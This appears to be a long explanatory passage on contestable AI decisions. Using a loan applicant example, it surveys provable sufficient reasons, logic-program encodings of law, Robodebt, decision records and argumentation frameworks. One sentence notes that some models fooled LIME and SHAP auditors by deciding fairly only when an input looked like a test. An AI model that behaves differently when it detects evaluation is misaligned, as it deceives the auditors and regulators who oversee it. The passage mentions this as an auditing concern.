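Finding one sufficient reason is harder for some kinds of model than for others. Marques-Silva lists decision trees among the models for which the work grows only moderately with size. The task is hard in the worst case for random forests, which take a vote among many trees, and for rule lists, even though people find rule lists easy to read. Worst cases can be rare in practice, however, and he cites a study in which computing sufficient reasons for random forests was faster than using methods that offer no guarantee.

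Large neural networks remain the main difficulty. Researchers have made progress on them mostly by accepting a weaker guarantee that covers only inputs very similar to the actual one. For a loan, this might mean applicants whose income is within £200 of Ana's. This restriction lets researchers use programs built to check whether tiny changes to a picture could fool a network.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) also avoids testing features one at a time. Dropping several together is risky, as Ana's case shows. Either her debt or her missing guarantor can be dropped from the explanation, but dropping both destroys the guarantee. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much dropping each feature could reduce the current result's lead. If the lead is 10 points and the limits for three features are 2, 3 and 7, the program can drop the first two together, but not all three.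 The limits can overestimate the real effect, so some irrelevant features stay in the explanation.

The paper tests FAME on a ResNet, an image network with several layers, that sorts pictures of 1,024 pixels into ten classes. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's main stage took about 32 minutes per picture and showed that an average of 476 pixels could vary without affecting the result. The paper gives a lower figure, 241, for the full procedure and doesn't explain the difference. Either way, more than half the picture remains in the explanation. The guarantee also covers only changes of up to 2 steps in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255.

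De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, went up to a network with 230,000 artificial neurons and 17 million weights. It took an average of 74 minutes to explain the classification of a handwritten digit and 109 minutes for a small colour photograph. With the usual definition of an explanation, the same work took about four and seven hours. (These averages come from only three pictures each.)

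When the solver runs out of time on a pixel, the usual method adds that pixel to the explanation. De Palma and colleagues instead put it in a separate group of unknowns, which accounts for much of the time saved. For the digit images, which have 784 pixels, an average of 207 pixels could help to change the result and 249 were unknown. They chose networks that earlier researchers had trained to be easy to verify, and they describe even these as small compared with those in many real applications.

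None of these methods work on models nearly as large as a large language model. But a lender whose model uses a few dozen facts and a moderate number of decision trees could probably give every refused applicant a proven reason within seconds.

### What a proof leaves open

Proven reasons can be long. In the 2018 experiments, they contained 60.5% of the features on average. For one dataset with 14 features, they ranged from one feature to all 14 and averaged almost nine. A refusal letter that lists nine facts, all needed for the guarantee, isn't much easier to use than the whole application.

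One remedy is a probabilistic explanation, which only has to make a different decision unlikely (for example, less than 5% likely) rather than impossible. Such an explanation resembles an anchor, although the program may be able to calculate the probability exactly instead of estimating it from samples. As with an anchor, the applicant may be one of the exceptions or may wrongly think there are none.

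Ordinary sufficient reasons also have trouble with numerical features, because they can only repeat the exact values on file, such as "your debts are £14,312". *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) recommends using ranges. In its example, a decision tree returns "yes" for someone aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The more general reason is that the person is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. Similarly, telling Ana that her debts are above £10,000 would give her a target.

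The guarantee also covers applicants who couldn't exist. Suppose the lender never accepts a guarantor for anyone with a recent career break. The break alone would then determine the decision in every real case, but a solver that hasn't been given this policy would still add high debt or the lack of a guarantor to the reason. Ana might waste weeks paying off her debt and looking for a guarantor. Marques-Silva mentions work on inferring which combinations are impossible and giving that information to the solver. But if the program infers this from past records, it may rule out rare but real people, whom the guarantee would no longer cover.

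Considering every input makes it harder for a lender to deceive an auditor. The models that fooled LIME and SHAP made fair decisions whenever an application looked like a test. A solver analyses the whole formula, including the part that detects tests, instead of running test cases that the model could detect. The lender could still give the auditor a different model from the one it uses.

An explanation also can't be more meaningful than the features it uses. When Ignatiev and colleagues explained why a network recognised a handwritten 1, their program tried to drop pixels in order from the top left to the bottom right, which left a patch at the bottom of the picture as the explanation. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a different patch, and both explanations were logically correct. Some of the necessary pixels were outside the digit and had to be dark to rule out a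 3. Ana can recognise and check her four features, but a lender that fed its model thousands of coded details from her bank statements could give her a proven reason that she couldn't understand.

Even a short, clear reason applies only to the model it was derived from. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the voting records of members of the US Congress and derived a reason why each network classified the same person as a Republican. The reasons included between three and five of the 16 votes, depending on the network. A lender that retrained its model might have to give Ana a different reason for the same refusal, or might approve her.

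The proof also does not show whether the model's rule is a good one. If a lender's model refused everyone born on a Tuesday, the lender could prove that this fact alone was a sufficient reason for each refusal.

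## Decisions made or checked by explicit rules

In the methods described so far, a learning algorithm produces a model and people then try to understand it. In an older approach, people write the rules, a program applies them to a case, and the steps it took are the explanation. A rule list learned from data on past borrowers gives similar steps, but there is no law or policy to check its rules against.

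### A nationality law as a program

The best-known example is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic. Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote the translation in two months without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules.

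Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act makes a person born in the UK a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the UK. Slightly simplified, this becomes three rules:

- A person acquires citizenship at birth if the person was born in the UK, the date was on or after 1 January 1983, and the person had a qualifying parent on that date.
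- A person has a qualifying parent if a parent is a British citizen on that date.
- A person has a qualifying parent if a parent is settled in the UK on that date.

The programming language Prolog applies such rules backwards. To establish a conclusion, it tries to establish each condition, which may be the conclusion of another rule. When no rule or stored fact settles a condition, the program asks the user.

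One test question was whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The answer was yes, with this derivation:

1. On 31 December 1982 Peter's father, William, was a citizen of the UK and Colonies with the right to live in the UK. He therefore became a British citizen the next day, under section 11(1).
2. So Peter had a qualifying parent when he was born on 3 May 1983.
3. Peter was born in the UK, so he acquired citizenship at birth, under section 1(1).
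4. He was alive on 16 January 1984 and had not lost his citizenship, so he was still a citizen.

Users could type "why" to learn which rule had prompted a question, and "how" to see the steps that led to a result. Anyone who disputed Peter's citizenship would have to dispute a particular line, for example by arguing that William wasn't his father or that the program misstated section 11.

### Exceptions and missing facts

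Section 11(1) begins "Subject to subsection (2)", which excludes certain people, so Sergot and colleagues added the condition "and not prevented by subsection (2)" to the rule. The program treats a "not" condition as true when every attempt to prove the opposite fails, a method called negation as failure. This works well for exceptions because nobody has to prove that no exception applies, but it assumes that anything the program can't prove is false.

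That assumption can produce absurd results. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents are unknown, the program can't find a qualifying parent. If it treated this as proof that there was none, it would deny the baby the citizenship the Act provides. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by making the user supply any evidence against the baby's claim.

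Suppose Ana's lender rewrites its policy as a logic program and adds an exception for parental leave:

1. Approve if the applicant is employed and has no disqualifying break.
2. Approve if the applicant has a guarantor and no high debt.
3. A break is disqualifying if it is recent and was not parental leave.
4. Refuse if neither of the first two rules leads to an approval.

Even with the new exception, the program refuses Ana again, because her file doesn't give the reason for her break. The program can't show that the break was parental leave, so it treats it as disqualifying. Once somebody enters the information from her employer's letter, the third rule no longer applies to her and the first one approves the loan. In ordinary logic, an extra fact can never remove a conclusion that already followed, but in this program it can, so it matters a lot whether Ana has a way to add facts to her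 file.

Missing facts can also help an applicant. If the lender forgot to record somebody's debts, the program would treat that person as having no high debt. An unrecorded career break would help in the same way, but a missing job, guarantor or reason for a break would count against the applicant. The lender could avoid both kinds of mistake by having the program prompt for anything missing from the file.

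Refusals are also harder to explain than approvals, because they consist of failed attempts. Prolog checks a rule's conditions in order and stops at the first failure. On the second rule, it would stop because Ana has no guarantor and never check her debt. A letter copied from this trace would leave out the debt, so a useful letter would have to list every condition she doesn't meet.

### Words such as "reasonable"

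The Nationality Act contains vague expressions, including "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues had the program assume that these expressions applied and give a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes this as bracketing the vague concept and leaving the user to confirm that it applies.

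If the lender promised to ignore career breaks taken "for a reasonable cause", the program could conclude that Ana should get the loan if her cause was reasonable. That narrows the dispute to one question, but a person still has to answer it. The lender could instead add a rule of thumb that counts up to 12 months spent caring for a child as reasonable. The program could then decide by itself, but it would refuse a parent who took 13 months off to care for a seriously ill child.

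The Nationality Act suited this approach unusually well. Its vague terms occur only at the lowest level of detail, below questions about dates, places and parents, and in 1983 it had no case law yet. Sergot and colleagues stressed that they had not tackled legal reasoning in general. If a law's main test is whether somebody behaved reasonably, a program can organise the facts but does not help with the hardest part of the decision.

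### Checking an opaque model against written norms

A lender can keep its neural network and use explicit rules to check the network's decisions. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) propose that every contestable system come with a "compliance contract", a list of requirements in a formal language. Lawyers and developers identify the laws that apply, turn them into concrete requirements, and discuss the result with others in the organisation and, if possible, with users and regulators. When somebody contests a decision, a monitoring program checks whether the decision met the requirements.

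The paper's example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline, but stressed that using an algorithm to set the prices made no difference. A contract for such a system could contain two norms. The airline must sell out cheaper groups of seats before offering more expensive ones, and the price of each group must stay within 30% of its average on the same route and day over the previous five years. If that average was €200, any fare from €140 to €260 would satisfy the second norm.

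A passenger who objected to a 30% increase could therefore lose under this contract. Aler Tubella and colleagues want regulators to approve the norms in advance, so that a company can answer a complaint by showing that it followed them. The negotiation over the norms, in which the passenger may not have taken part, then matters at least as much as the check.

Ana's lender could adopt the norm that *if a break was parental leave, the decision must be the same as it would have been without the break*. The monitor would run the network again on Ana's application with the break removed. The network would approve this application, and the monitor would report a violation because Ana had been refused. Nobody would need to understand the network, but the monitor would have to use the version that refused her, with otherwise the same inputs. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore require organisations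 to keep old versions and record the relevant circumstances of each decision.

They suggest that an organisation could save money by checking only the decisions that people contest, but mistakes would then go uncorrected for anyone who doesn't complain. Ana's lender could check every refusal that followed a career break, since one more run of the network would cost almost nothing, but it would need to ask applicants the reason for the break.

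Aler Tubella and colleagues describe a proposal, not a working system. They expect it to work best where the regulation is clear and concerns the system's own behaviour more than the outside world.

In 2021, Henin and Le Métayer, who think a justification must appeal to a standard outside the system, proposed a more ambitious tool called Algocate. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, it lets people contest decisions by citing norms, and interactively generates evidence for and against a decision. In a dispute over Ana's loan, the lender might cite a norm against lending to people with high debt and no guarantor, and Ana might cite one against penalising parental leave. Both norms apply to her case, so the tool needs a ranking of their strength.

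Freiesleben and colleagues like the idea of building on norms but object that Algocate is hard to use in practice. It needs a complete logical specification of the norms and an ordering of arguments by strength.

A complete list of norms matters less if the tool only has to find violations. If Ana's refusal breaks one written norm, the tool can show that even if the lender has forgotten ten others. But an incomplete list can't show that a decision is acceptable, since the decision may violate a norm nobody wrote down, so a successful complaint would be stronger evidence than a failed one.

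The ordering is a harder problem. Laws sometimes supply it, as the Nationality Act does with "Subject to subsection (2)". In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) had already suggested that an argument's strength could come from such an explicit exception or could itself be open to dispute. In their example, a lender says that nobody over 18 can have a youth loan, and the applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 can. If the loan conditions contain that exception, the applicant wins. If strength can be disputed, the lender needn't rank every pair of norms in advance. But if the conditions didn't settle whether debt or parental leave matters more, a person would have to decide, and Ana could reasonably ask who that person was.

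### Translating the rules

All these systems depend on an accurate translation from ordinary language into logic. Sergot and colleagues worked by trial and error, because they kept having to rewrite earlier rules when they reached later sections of the Act. For example, section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, which can change who legally counts as the father. The rule "z is a parent of x" therefore had to become "z is a parent of x on a certain date". They pointed out that a program can rigorously derive conclusions from the rules, but there is no equally rigorous way to show that the rules are right.

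Language models can now draft such rules, and a solver can check a decision against the draft. But the solver proves only that the decision agrees with the draft, which may misstate the policy. Suppose the lender's policy, after listing the two routes to a loan, adds: "Refuse everyone else, unless the break was parental leave." A language model could translate this in two ways:

- Parental leave doesn't count as a career break.
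- The lender never refuses anyone whose career break was parental leave.

Ana gets the loan under either translation, so testing the program on her case wouldn't reveal the difference. For applicants who took parental leave, the first translation approves five of the eight combinations of employment, debt and guarantor, while the second approves all eight. The other three combinations describe unemployed applicants with high debt, no guarantor or both, and a lender probably wouldn't want to approve them.

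If the lender has two translations of its policy, a solver can find such cases by searching for an applicant who would be approved under one and refused under the other. A person can then say which result the policy's writers intended. This doesn't help if both translations contain the same misunderstanding, so somebody who knows the policy still has to read the rules. Sergot and colleagues kept their rules close to the wording and structure of the Act partly so that a reader could compare the two clause by clause.

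The number of wrong rules is also a poor measure of a translation's quality, because one mistake in the definition of "parent" could affect thousands of people, while ten in a section that nobody uses might affect no one.

### Robodebt

A program can apply a rule perfectly even if the rule is unlawful. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that looked for overpaid benefits by averaging people's yearly income, worked roughly like this:

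1. Unless payslips show otherwise, a person's income in each fortnight is the yearly income divided by 26.
2. If the benefit for a fortnight was higher than that income allowed, the person owes the difference.

For a seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months, the derivation gives an income of $1,000 in every fortnight and has no missing steps. But under Australian law, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt raised in this way against Deanna Amato was invalid, because averaged income couldn't establish that she owed the money. In 2020 the government announced it would refund about 470,000 debts.

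The first rule treats missing evidence much as negation as failure does. If a person couldn't find old payslips, Robodebt assumed the average was correct. The Nationality Act also makes an assumption about abandoned babies when evidence is missing, but Parliament wrote that assumption into the law. Robodebt's assumption had no such authority, and it worked against people who often had little money and few records.

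A decision is traceable if a person can follow its steps from the facts and rules to the result. To justify the decision, an organisation must also show that it was entitled to use those rules. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's age. To justify this under anti-discrimination law, the lender would have to show that it was following an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to be of legal age and to finish repaying before they retire.

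A trace still helps, because it shows people which of these points to dispute. A Robodebt recipient who saw "$1,000 in each fortnight" could compare the figure with a payslip, and a lawyer could compare the averaging rule with the law. The remedy depends on what is wrong. According to *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026), a court that finds wrong inputs or a wrongly applied rule can cancel the decision and order a new one. If the criteria are unlawful, it can declare them unlawful, order a redesign and temporarily stop the system. Correcting one recipient's fortnightly figures would have left Robodebt's averaging rule in use for everyone else.

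The same study lists missing logs as a separate failure. If logs are missing, a court can order disclosure or draw an adverse inference, which means it assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the organisation's case.

### What a decision record has to keep

Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She knows the result, but can't verify it, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. *Record Sufficiency*, published in November 2026, asks what an organisation would have to write down for somebody in this position. It proposes ten questions that a record should answer, seven of which matter for a challenge. Ana's record might answer those seven like this:

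| Question | Answer in Ana's record | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the claim, and who made it? | The credit model rated her loan too risky | Check that the lender considered the right application |
| What material did the lender use? | Employed, recent career break, high debt, no guarantor | Correct a wrong entry |
| Who or what decided? | Model version 12, under the credit department's authority | Ask whether the department had approved that version |
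| Which rule applied, and how? | The break ruled out the first route; debt and no guarantor ruled out the second | Object to counting parental leave |
| What is the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this loan only | Object if the lender uses it against a later application |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | The break still counts as recent | Ask for a new decision once it doesn't |
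| Where can she challenge it, and on what grounds? | The complaints team, for wrong facts or a wrong rule | Send her employer's letter there |

A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong. In one invented example, a system uses a rule to flag changes made to medical trials after patients have started to enrol. The record shows that the system flagged a change made before the trial began. Anyone who applies the rule to the dates in the record can find the mistake, and the record also includes where to report it.

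The organisation should normally make the record when it makes the decision, because later readers can't tell an accurate reconstruction from an excuse. American courts apply a similar principle to government agencies, which may elaborate on their original reason but not supply a new one. By that standard, a lender that refused Ana because of her career break couldn't later defend the refusal by giving a different reason.

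Software can check whether a record is complete in form, but not whether it is useful or true. In one test, a record with all 19 important answers blank passed a basic format check. Stricter checks caught the blanks but accepted a record that falsely reported a divided vote as unanimous. Only comparing the record with a log kept by someone else would have exposed the false report.

Real records can be nearly as empty. The study examined 25 statements from a public EU database in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen contained no written explanation of why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. None of the statements named a way to challenge the decision. EU law requires platforms to give affected users that information, but the public database has no field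 for it. The sample was small, and a language model graded the statements before the researcher checked them.

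## Disputes represented as arguments and counterarguments

Ana's letter from her employer may not settle the matter, since the lender can question it or ask for better proof, and Ana can answer. Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute like this as a set of arguments, records which ones attack which, and works out which ones can be accepted. Leofante and colleagues, whose tiny loan model was the starting point for Ana's, argue that contestable AI needs computational argumentation.

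### What a contestable system needs

One account of contestability has five components. The organisation has a model that makes decisions, a method of explaining them, and a method of redress, which changes a decision or the model after a successful challenge. The challenger, who may be a person or another AI system, has a way to produce grounds for the challenge. Both sides also need a way to interact, either in ordinary language or in a fixed format.

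A challenger can object to an output, to the reasoning behind it, or to the whole model. She can object to an output, such as a refused application, without knowing the reason for it. But if she learns that she was refused because of her career break, she can send evidence that her employer encouraged her to take it for training.

People need to see the steps in a decision's reasoning to object to them. In Leofante and colleagues' model, anyone who has taken a career break doesn't count as continuously employed, and only continuously employed people get loans. An applicant who sees both steps can argue that parental leave shouldn't interrupt employment. A SHAP value for "career break" wouldn't show her that the model treats a break as an interruption. A regulator could object to the whole model, without mentioning any applicant, by asking why loans should depend on continuous employment.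 Redress might mean changing the definition of continuous employment to allow breaks for parental leave or training.

Leofante and colleagues think argumentation suits contestable AI because researchers have already used it for each part of the process. Arguments can explain a decision and give grounds for challenging it, and there are methods for revising a set of arguments and for using them in a dialogue. But they concede that combining these methods into a complete system will take considerable engineering, and that modern AI systems will probably require programs that can handle very large sets of arguments.

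The word "needs" in their title is stronger than their argument supports. They accept that other logical methods could support parts of the process, and some challenges don't require argumentation. If a clerk recorded a career break that Ana never took, the lender can correct the entry and run the model again. Argumentation is more useful when each side disputes the other's objections.

### Working out which arguments stand

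Much of the field builds on Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, who set out to make precise the old idea that whoever has the last word wins. His theory ignores the content of arguments and keeps only the attacks between them. An argumentation framework is a pair

AF = (AR, attacks)

where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a list of pairs. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B.

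A set of arguments S defends an argument A if S contains an attacker of every argument that attacks A. Every set therefore defends all arguments that nothing attacks. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, and it is the most cautious answer to which arguments stand. To find it in a small framework, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those they defend, and repeats until there is nothing left to add.

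Suppose Ana's lender has a policy of ignoring career breaks taken as parental leave. The dispute then has four arguments, each of which attacks the one before it:

1. Refuse the loan, because Ana has had a recent career break.
2. The break was parental leave, which the policy excludes.
3. There is no proof of parental leave on file.
4. A letter from Ana's employer proves it.

| Step | Without the letter | With the letter |
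|---|---|---|
| Start with the arguments that nothing attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Add the arguments they defend | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Repeat | No change | No change |

Without the letter, the lack of proof defeats Ana's objection, so the refusal stands. When Ana adds the letter, she adds one argument and one attack, which restore her objection and overturn the refusal. The lender hasn't rewritten any rules or deleted any arguments.

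Defeating the argument for a refusal isn't enough to get Ana the loan. The framework must also contain an argument for approving it, such as "Approve the loan, because Ana is employed", which argument 1 attacks. Once the letter arrives, argument 2 defends this argument too, so it stands.

The logic program with an exception for parental leave gave the same results because, as Dung shows, argumentation can work as logic programming with negation as failure. Two rules are enough: an argument stands if nothing defeats it, and an argument that stands defeats any argument it attacks. The framework's main advantage for Ana is that it keeps the losing arguments, so a reviewer can see that she raised parental leave, that the lender wanted proof, and that she supplied it.

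### When neither side has the last word

Now suppose the lender says the letter is a forgery, and Ana insists it is genuine. The accusation and the letter attack each other, so every argument now has an attacker. The grounded extension is built up from unattacked arguments, so it is empty, and neither the refusal nor Ana's objection is accepted.

Dung discusses a well-known example with the same structure. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. A cautious reasoner concludes neither. Dung also defines a bolder answer called a preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack each other and that together defend every argument in the set. Ana's dispute has two preferred extensions. One contains the letter and her objection, and the other contains the forgery claim, the lack of proof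 and the refusal.

This describes the disagreement correctly, but the lender still has to decide whether to grant the loan. If a refusal requires an argument that stands, the lender can't refuse her. If a successful complaint requires one, the refusal remains in force. The framework doesn't determine which side has the burden of proof, so a law or policy has to assign it.

### What the arguments contain

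Dung's theory leaves out the content of arguments, so the reasons why one argument attacks another have to come from elsewhere. One source is argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, each with critical questions that point to its likely weaknesses. *Arguments, stories and evidence* (2010) applies these schemes to reasoning about evidence in legal cases.

One common scheme is to argue that something is probably true because somebody in a position to know says it is. The critical questions are whether the person is in a position to know, whether they are honest, and whether they actually said it. Ana's employer knows whether she was on parental leave, so a lender that doubts the letter would do better to ask whether the employer wrote it. Ana could prepare for that question by enclosing the personnel department's phone number.

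Structured systems build arguments from facts and rules, and derive the attacks between them rather than requiring a person to specify them. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) describes several such systems, including ASPIC+, which uses strict rules that always hold and defeasible rules that normally hold but have exceptions. An opponent can attack an argument's premise, its conclusion, or the use of a defeasible rule in a particular case.

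These attacks require different evidence. If the clerk had invented the career break, Ana would attack the premise of the lender's argument. By raising parental leave, she instead accepts that premise but denies that the rule about career breaks applies to her. When the lender says there is no proof on file, it attacks her premise that the break was parental leave.

### A police system for fraudulent web shops

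The Dutch police use an argumentation-based tool for online trade fraud. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* describes how the tool assesses reports from the public about problems such as fake web shops. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) illustrates its method with a modified version of the tool, partly because the real system can't be published.

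In their version, a complaint about a shop normally leads to an investigation. If the police investigate and the shop's web address looks suspicious, they normally conclude that the shop is fraudulent. A retracted complaint blocks the investigation, unless the police know the owner. Registration with the chamber of commerce blocks the conclusion, unless the shop recently lost its registration.

Borg and Bex work through a case in which all these exceptions apply, with 12 arguments and nine attacks. The grounded extension contains only four arguments, which state undisputed facts, and leaves open whether the shop is fraudulent. The argument that somebody retracted the complaint and its counterargument, that the retraction doesn't count, attack each other, as do two arguments about the registration. Because each dispute can be resolved either way, there are four preferred extensions, and only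 one includes the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. A cautious police officer would therefore have to settle both disputes before acting.

Their main proposal is a way to answer the question "Why this rather than that?", which is often what people mean when they ask "Why this?" The program looks for arguments that help explain both why one conclusion stands and why the other doesn't. Before the letter arrives, Ana might ask why the lender refused her instead of accepting that she was on parental leave. The lack of proof both defends the refusal and defeats her objection, so the program answers that there is no proof of parental leave on file. That answer would be useful in a refusal letter, because she would know exactly what to send. If she only asks "Why?", the program can find the competing conclusion by itself, since the framework records what conflicts with what.

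The real system is secret, which limits how much such explanations can help a shop owner. The police have good reason not to publish their criteria for fraud, but an owner who can't see a rule can't easily argue that it has another exception.

### Arguing from past cases

The police system starts from written rules. Ana's lender may have no such rules if it uses a neural network, but it does have the cases it used to train the network. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma treat such training cases as precedents and argue from them as lawyers do. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson had earlier expressed this kind of legal reasoning as argument schemes.

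Prakken and Ratsma's method needs the past cases, the model's decision, and knowledge of which outcome each fact favours. To explain Ana's refusal, the program cites a similar applicant whom the lender also refused. Suppose this applicant is Carl, who had a job, a recent career break, no guarantor and little debt. Ana is like him except that she has high debt, which makes her application weaker, so a lender that stands by its refusal of Carl has to refuse her too.

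Suppose instead that the closest precedent is Dora, who had a recent career break, high debt and a guarantor but no job. Someone arguing for Ana can point out that Ana has a job. The program may generate the counterargument that Dora's guarantor was just as good. This justification for the refusal assumes that a job is worth no more than a guarantor, and Ana can dispute that assumption.

However, the lender's rule contains no such comparison. Under that rule, Ana's job can't help her because of her recent break. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that their explanations can differ completely from how the model works. The explanations are meant to show what somebody would have to accept to justify the decision, not how the model reached it. The method therefore gives Ana something to argue about, but it can't identify which facts made the difference.

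The method also assumes that each fact counts independently, so it can't represent a rule in which having a guarantor helps only applicants without high debt. The comparison with Carl is still valid, because no fact in the lender's rule helps some applicants and harms others. Such comparisons could fail with a more complicated model, which might count a long career break against a young applicant but in favor of an older one.

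Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on data about mushrooms, a company's customers and university admissions. With all the data available, more than 90% of cases in each set had a precedent like Carl, with no relevant difference in the person's favour, so the rest of the method, including its distinctions and replies, was rarely needed. Many cases also had several equally good precedents, so a lender could choose the one that looked best.

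They then used the method to explain other models' predictions, some of which were wrong. The table shows how often the method found a precedent with no relevant difference.

| Data | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| University admissions | 95.1% | 68.8% |

In the customer data, finding such a precedent is almost no evidence that a prediction is right. The data are inconsistent, meaning that some people with a stronger case for an outcome got the opposite one, so the same person can have a perfect precedent for each outcome. If the lender's records were like this, Ana might be able to answer Carl's refusal with an equally good precedent for approval.

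Past loans also lack the authority of precedents if the lender trained its network on whether people repaid them. Carl's default is evidence about people like him, but nobody chose it, whereas a court chooses how to decide a case and can be expected to decide the next one consistently.

### Contesting as a formal dialogue

Dignum and colleagues propose that people contest decisions in a dialogue with fixed rules. The person affected and a representative of the organisation take turns, and each new argument has to change whether the decision stands. The model can remain opaque, because the two sides argue about its inputs and outputs and whether the decision complies with agreed requirements.

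The representative may begin by asserting that Ana's loan should be refused. If Ana asserts the opposite, the representative has to give a reason, such as her career break. Ana can then attack either the reason or the facts behind it. Arguments range in strength from bare assertions to those based on recorded facts, though even the strongest can be wrong. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough reply. If the representative has none, Ana's appeal succeeds, and the lender may become obliged, for example, to change the decision.

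Dignum and colleagues list the kinds of argument people might use. Someone might point to a factual error, to a similar applicant who got a loan, or to unfairness. They might also object that the organisation has put a fact in the wrong category, for example by counting adult children as dependants. Ana makes this kind of objection when she complains that the lender counts parental leave as an ordinary career break.

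The organisation would have to decide in advance which kinds of argument to allow. If Ana's lender allowed factual corrections but no arguments about fairness, she could dispute whether she took a break but not whether the lender should hold parental leave against her. Dignum and colleagues accept that people should also be able to contest which kinds of argument are allowed.

A dialogue like this also favours people who are good at arguing. If Ana didn't know that the policy excluded parental leave, she would run out of replies and lose, even though a winning reply existed. A caseworker could suggest that reply, or the program could search the policy for exceptions.

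Loizos Michael, one of Dignum's co-authors, and Christodoulos Ioannou have built a prototype arbitrator for such dialogues. Dignum and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which rights people should have in these dialogues and how to turn those rights into formal obligations.

### Who writes the arguments

Calculating a grounded extension is routine once the arguments and attacks have been chosen, but the outcome depends heavily on who chooses them. If the lender hadn't included argument 3, about the lack of proof, nothing would attack Ana's claim of parental leave and she would win without a letter. By including it, the lender gives her the burden of proof. The calculation is correct in both cases, so checking it wouldn't show whether that burden is fair.

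Omitting an argument can do as much damage as including an unfair one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the formal guarantees hold only if the arguments taken from a text are accurate and complete. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that language models suggest arguments while a separate program decides which to accept. This stops the language model from deciding the outcome by itself, but it would not restore a missing argument, such as an exception for parental leave.

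Winning a single dispute may also not help the next parent. To correct the reasoning for everyone, Ana would have to change a framework that the lender uses in all its cases. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tries to make such changes possible.

### Arguments drawn from a neural network

Some researchers extract arguments from an existing model instead of writing them by hand. Depending on the method, the extracted arguments either describe the model's computation or only imitate it. Čyras and colleagues distinguish systems that decide using arguments, argument frameworks that represent another system completely, and frameworks that only approximate one. They place the neural network methods they survey in the last group.

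*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) explains a neural network's decisions using some of its inner units. In a network that sorts news articles by topic, it treats these units as intermediate arguments linking an article's words to the predicted topic, and shows each as a word cloud. This gives more insight into the computation than LIME, which only runs the model on altered inputs, but it is still a simplified picture of the network.

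The difference matters when somebody wins an argument. Suppose such a picture of the lender's network contained a unit labelled "unstable work" that attacked Ana's approval, and she showed that parental leave isn't unstable work. Her argument wouldn't change the network's weights, so the network would make the same decision about the next parent. To provide real redress, the lender would have to change the network.

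Leofante and colleagues mention FIND, a tool for text classifiers that shows people what some of the network's units respond to, lets them switch off units they object to, and then retrains the network to work without them. Switching a unit off also tests the explanation. If the decision stays the same, the unit probably wasn't as important as the explanation suggested, although another unit may have been performing the same function.

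### Whether people find such explanations useful

There is little evidence so far that argument-based explanations are easier to use, although supporters often point out that people naturally explain things by arguing. In *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?*, Kampik, Rago and colleagues, who work in the field, report few user studies and no major real-world successes, though they list the police fraud system among the first steps. They complain that researchers often concentrate on mathematical properties, such as whether an explanation uses the smallest set of arguments that guarantees an outcome, without asking whether users want them.

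The study of news articles compared its explanations with those from LIME and SHAP in an experiment with 72 people, who rated how easy the explanations were to understand, how much insight they gave into the network, and how much trust they inspired. These ratings show what people like, but not whether they could use an explanation to find a mistake.

*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) compared three kinds of argument for a medical diagnosis. Users found arguments based on feature attribution the clearest and most plausible. They rated arguments based on counterfactuals or on ruling out other diagnoses lower, although these are more like a real dispute because they discuss alternatives. Users rated the completeness of all three as moderate at best, and most of the experts would not use them to explain a decision to a colleague.

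The largest experiments used a mock version of the Dutch police tool. According to *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, a survey of 717 people found that explanations of any kind increased people's trust and made them more likely to follow the tool's recommendation. A second survey, of 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people what to do to get the result they wanted. Like the Dublin experiment on court decisions, these surveys measured trust, which can rise even when the recommendation is wrong.

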